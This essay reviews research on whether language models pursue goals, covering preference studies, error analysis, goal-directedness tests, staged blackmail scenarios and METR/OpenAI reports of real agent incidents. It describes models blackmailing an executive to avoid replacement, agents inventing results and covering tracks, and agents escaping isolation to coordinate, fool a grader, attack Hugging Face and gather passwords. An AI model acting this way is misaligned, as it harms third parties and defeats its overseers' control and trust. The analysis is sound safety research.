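In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and made it choose one. They asked each question in both orders and usually ten times, because models don't always give the same answer.

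They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)/√(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better the utilities predict choices that the researchers left out of the calculation, the more consistent the model's preferences are.

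Larger models had more consistent preferences, with fewer of the cycles that a money pump exploits. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes. A model that answered at random would produce them in a quarter of sets, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible outcomes, as a utility maximiser would. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models picked the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

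GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models showed a stronger preference against having their values changed in future, though they mostly chose against outcomes in which AI gained power by force.

The ten-to-one exchange rate could mean that the model strongly favours one nationality, or that it favours it slightly and gives little weight to how many people are saved. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving *N* people from a country is *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. This is about ten if the *b*s differ by 2.3 and *a* is 1, but also if they differ by 0.23 and *a* is 0.1.

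### The effect of the question

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries using a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose that answer every time. The paper also found that superficial changes to survey questions, such as reversing the order of the answers, often shifted models' answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between real countries.

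Mazeika and colleagues had checked for many effects of this kind. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the wording and the labels, and put the questions after long passages about software. GPT-4o's overall ranking stayed much the same. They also found that some models always chose "A", or always "B", when they had no clear preference. Averaging over both orders of the options turns this habit into an even split. The utilities then fitted the other choices better, which suggests that the habit expressed indifference.

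These findings are compatible. A ranking of 500 widely varied outcomes will look stable if a model reliably prefers saving a child to getting a parrot, even if it has no settled view about two similar countries. But forced choices hide how often models have no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. A utility maximiser could answer "Equal Preference", since it can be indifferent between two options. "Depends" might indicate a preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes, or it might just mean that the question was too vague.

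GPT-4o's neutral answers don't prove that it values all lives equally, either. Developers train models to avoid offensive answers, and "No preference" is the obvious inoffensive answer here. A better test is whether the preferences affect anything else the model does.

### From choices to conduct

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran such a test on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first measured each model's preferences about religions, animals, countries and policies. The preferences were very consistent, and utilities fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the rest.

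They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's work won. The model had ranked this outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other language models judged which work was better, without seeing which outcome the sponsor would fund. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompt in other ways, to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice the difference.

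| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea to make a real effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result, from 8,400 pairs of prompts, is indistinguishable from chance. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives, the models did no better work than in a competition with no stated prize. A simple plea improved their work a great deal, so they weren't already doing their best.

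The models did worse work when the imaginary sponsor would fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the prize altogether. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. This suggests that training against particular outcomes can change how well a model works, while the preferences it shows in forced choices don't. They also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and what they refused to do. So the preferences may affect some kinds of behaviour and not others. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most capable models because of the cost.

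*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) found a similar gap in strategic games. When questioned directly, models gave answers that implied more concern for a partner's payoff and for the environment than their moves in the games did.

These results are partly reassuring for safety, because GPT-4o's apparent favouritism between nationalities may never affect its work, but they also mean that a model's kind answers to a questionnaire don't guarantee kind behaviour. For the basic case, the main lesson is that a model can rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring about the ones it ranks highest. The increasingly orderly preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found could exist in a system that never pursues anything unless somebody asks it to.

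### Systematic and random failures

Another way to look for goals is to examine mistakes. A system pursuing the wrong goal should err in the same direction each time, while a confused system should err in a different way on each attempt. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error into squared bias, which measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much the answers differ from each other. They call the variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

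Suppose the right answer is 10 and each of four models tries four times.

| Answers | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 11, 15, 11, 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 10, 12, 10, 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The fourth model is much more accurate than the third, but a larger share of its remaining error is random. So a model can get better even as the random share of its error rises.

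Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, real software problems, and questions about AI safety. They used a probability-based version of the measure for the multiple-choice questions, and for the software problems they looked at which tests each model's code passed.

The clearest result was that models' failures became more random the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of this. But when long and short attempts at the same question were compared, the long ones were about as accurate, and a substantially larger share of their errors was random.

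Model size had a less consistent effect. On easy questions, random error made up a smaller share of total error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, systematic error fell faster than random error. The networks seemed to learn which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

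If advanced AI fails like this, the basic case is weaker. Taking control of the world would require a long series of actions toward one goal, and random mistakes are unlikely to add up to that. Hägele and colleagues expect AI to cause something more like industrial accidents, which could still kill people but wouldn't adapt to attempts to stop them.

There are some good replies, including one from Hägele and colleagues themselves. All their main tasks had a clear right answer, and they think training had rewarded models for roughly the right thing. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model should become better at pursuing it, and this systematic error might account for most of its mistakes as other errors shrink. For example, a model that learned to fake test results would make the same kind of error every time. Hägele and colleagues conclude that research on badly specified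 rewards has become relatively more important.

The amount of error matters, as well as the share of it that is random. A model that makes very few mistakes could carry out a long plan even if all of them were random. The measure covers only departures from the right answer, so it can't show how competently a system would pursue a bad goal.

Small systematic errors can also come to outweigh random ones over time. Suppose a system takes 10,000 steps, each one unit to the left or right, and goes right 51% of the time. Each step is almost completely random. But over 10,000 steps the slight preference moves the system about 200 units to the right, while chance typically moves it only about 100 units either way, so randomness makes up about 20% of the squared error. Hägele and colleagues found the opposite over the lengths they tested, with longer attempts failing more randomly. This may be because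 an early mistake sends a model in a different direction on each attempt. Nobody knows whether longer attempts will still fail more randomly in systems that work for weeks and correct themselves as they go.

Combining several attempts reduces the random part of the error. In the table, averaging four independent attempts by the third model would cut its variance from 4 to 1 and leave its bias unchanged, so its random share would fall from 31% to 10%. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined up to 32 attempts by o4-mini. They point out that combining attempts is often impractical for agents, because many actions can't be undone and tried again.

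### Effort towards an assigned goal

A model can also fail because it doesn't try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities to achieve a given goal. They separate it from ability by comparing a model's result with the best it could have managed:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result)/(result with full use of its abilities − random result).

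Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. The model could reach 18 cm if it fully used its measuring skills, but it actually reaches 17 cm. Its score is 2/3 because it gains 2 of the possible 3 cm over random choice. A model with poor measuring skills can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. Models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Suppose two blocks are 9.5 and 10 cm tall. A model would pick the wrong one as the taller about 36% of the time after measuring each once, and about 7% of the time after measuring each 16 times. The researchers first tested how well a model could estimate heights when that was its only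 task, then gave it a larger task that depended on the same skill.

Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but most models fell clearly short on at least some tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait.

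These results fit Grace's picture of weak pseudo-agents quite well. A system that doesn't put in the effort to measure five blocks properly seems unlikely to take over the world to make sure of their heights. But the researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025 and had to leave out reasoning models, which kept inventing responses from the simulated world. Developers also have good commercial reasons to train their products to put more effort into tasks.

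The test covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that a model might have taken few measurements because earlier training had taught it to finish quickly, which is a kind of competing goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good performance becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems improve, because a system with bad aims might behave well when doing so serves those aims.

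### Staged temptations

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, looked for behaviour that served a model's aims at other people's expense. They gave 16 models from several developers the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model had instructions to promote American industry. It then found emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it with a model that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

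Some models attempted blackmail even when the model replacing them would have had the same goal. Loyalty to the assigned task doesn't explain this very well, because the replacement would have continued the task. The behavior looks more like self-preservation, or an imitation of it.

The obvious objection is that the scenario invites role-play. Language models learn from a huge number of stories, and a secret affair, a threatened character and a deadline strongly hint at what happens next. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had put the important facts unusually close together and left the model few other options. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute made a broader complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes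 and too readily saw human traits in animals.

One result counts against the simplest version of this objection. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said the situation was a test. If it had been knowingly playing along with a story, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it called a test. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, and a model absorbed in playing a character might also say that the character's situation was real.

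The role-play objection doesn't rule out harm. If a model sends a real blackmail email because the situation resembles a thriller, the executive still receives it. But role-play does make it less likely that the model has a stable goal it would pursue in other situations. Testing for such a goal requires observing agents in scenarios that don't invite role-play.

### Misbehaviour outside staged tests

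In May 2026, METR published a report on agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by inventing results or covering their tracks. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains that the collection leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It includes 24 incidents from public documents, and METR believes most of these incidents happened in real use. Thirteen of the 24 involved Claude Mythos Preview.

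Staged scenarios therefore can't be the only reason models misbehave. But we can't work out how often models misbehave from a list of incidents, because we don't know how many sessions went well. The public descriptions are also often too short to show why a model did what it did.

OpenAI has also described unwanted actions by an internal model that worked for long periods. OpenAI replayed a small set of those sessions with a new monitoring system, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the actions it missed to be of low severity. The result is encouraging, but the test used misbehavior that OpenAI had already found.

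Other cases came to light only because outsiders looked for them. In September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on an old German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised to set rules for disclosing such cases. We can't tell from the number of posts whether the agents had a shared purpose or were mostly leaving notes for themselves.

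### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented and most serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate them from each other and the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files with one another. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest were mostly or entirely GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

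Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the test required them to retrieve a hidden piece of data using one particular flaw, and an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved that way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

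The agents soon found a shortcut to the hidden data, but they had read a paper about the test and believed that a grader would also check how they got the data. They spent days trying to fool this grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

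### Error, persistence or a goal of their own?

The mistake about the grader explains why the agents carried on, but not why they were willing to break into another company's computers. Many of them recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Their failure also wasn't random in Hägele and colleagues' sense, since hundreds of agents worked toward the same end for days.

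Persistence explains more, since OpenAI says the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked. But the agents were pursuing a passing score, and to get it they were willing to abandon the assigned task, which allowed only one way of retrieving the data. Training probably encouraged this, because OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating were rewarded and became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The agents' aim was therefore much closer to what developers had rewarded than to what they wanted.

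The way the agents treated each other is harder to explain as persistence. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the rest. Others pressured them to do it. One reluctant agent counted fairness to the group as a reason to go ahead. OpenAI says some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting passwords that might help the group.

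Nobody had assigned the agents that aim, so it is the closest thing in these cases to a goal of their own. It may still have a fairly ordinary origin. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams, and thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of that. METR describes agents that were generally inclined to help "peers" and believed that research into cheating would be useful to everyone. Their shared project was still to pass a test, and METR's findings don't show agents that wanted power for some purpose beyond that. They do show agents gathering access because it might be useful, which is what instrumental convergence predicts for a wide range of goals.

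Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. But the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another agent invented a risky kind of experiment, watched others try it, and dropped its own attempt because it might fail its task.

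This case is hard to reconcile with the idea that today's agents are only weak pseudo-agents. Grace's tidying robot never looks for a new way to tidy the house, but these agents kept looking for new ways to pass, planned several steps ahead, divided up the work and adapted when something failed. They were goal-directed in the behavioural sense, and they didn't need to be utility maximisers to do serious harm. At least some of them also reasoned explicitly from the outcome they were pursuing to actions that might achieve it.

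The agents didn't need to be especially coherent, either. OpenAI says that the group "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence", and its agents sometimes overwrote each other's work. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Yet METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a long time. A group can check and repeat its members' work, which reduces the effect of their random mistakes but doesn't change an aim they share. *The Hot Mess of AI* measured models working by themselves, so its findings are less reassuring about groups.

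METR's inquiry has some unusual weaknesses. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although it was one of the models involved and they found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that the agents had falsified, apparently as small trials. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes otherwise. A LessWrong commenter objected to OpenAI getting credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms.

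The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, many of the tasks were impossible, and the main model was exceptionally persistent. The 1,200 agents were a small share of those launched. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators nevertheless called the incident a major warning shot and said it might be the last. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot and expects many other models to reach similar abilities soon.

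METR's inquiry didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. To narrow down the explanation, developers could give agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible, and see whether the behaviour stops. If it does, the main problem is probably persistence, which may be fairly easy to reduce. Developers could also tell agents in the middle of a run that they have already passed. An agent whose only goal was to pass should then stop trying to fool the grader. If it kept helping other agents fool the grader, that would be much better evidence of a goal that persisted after the task was complete.
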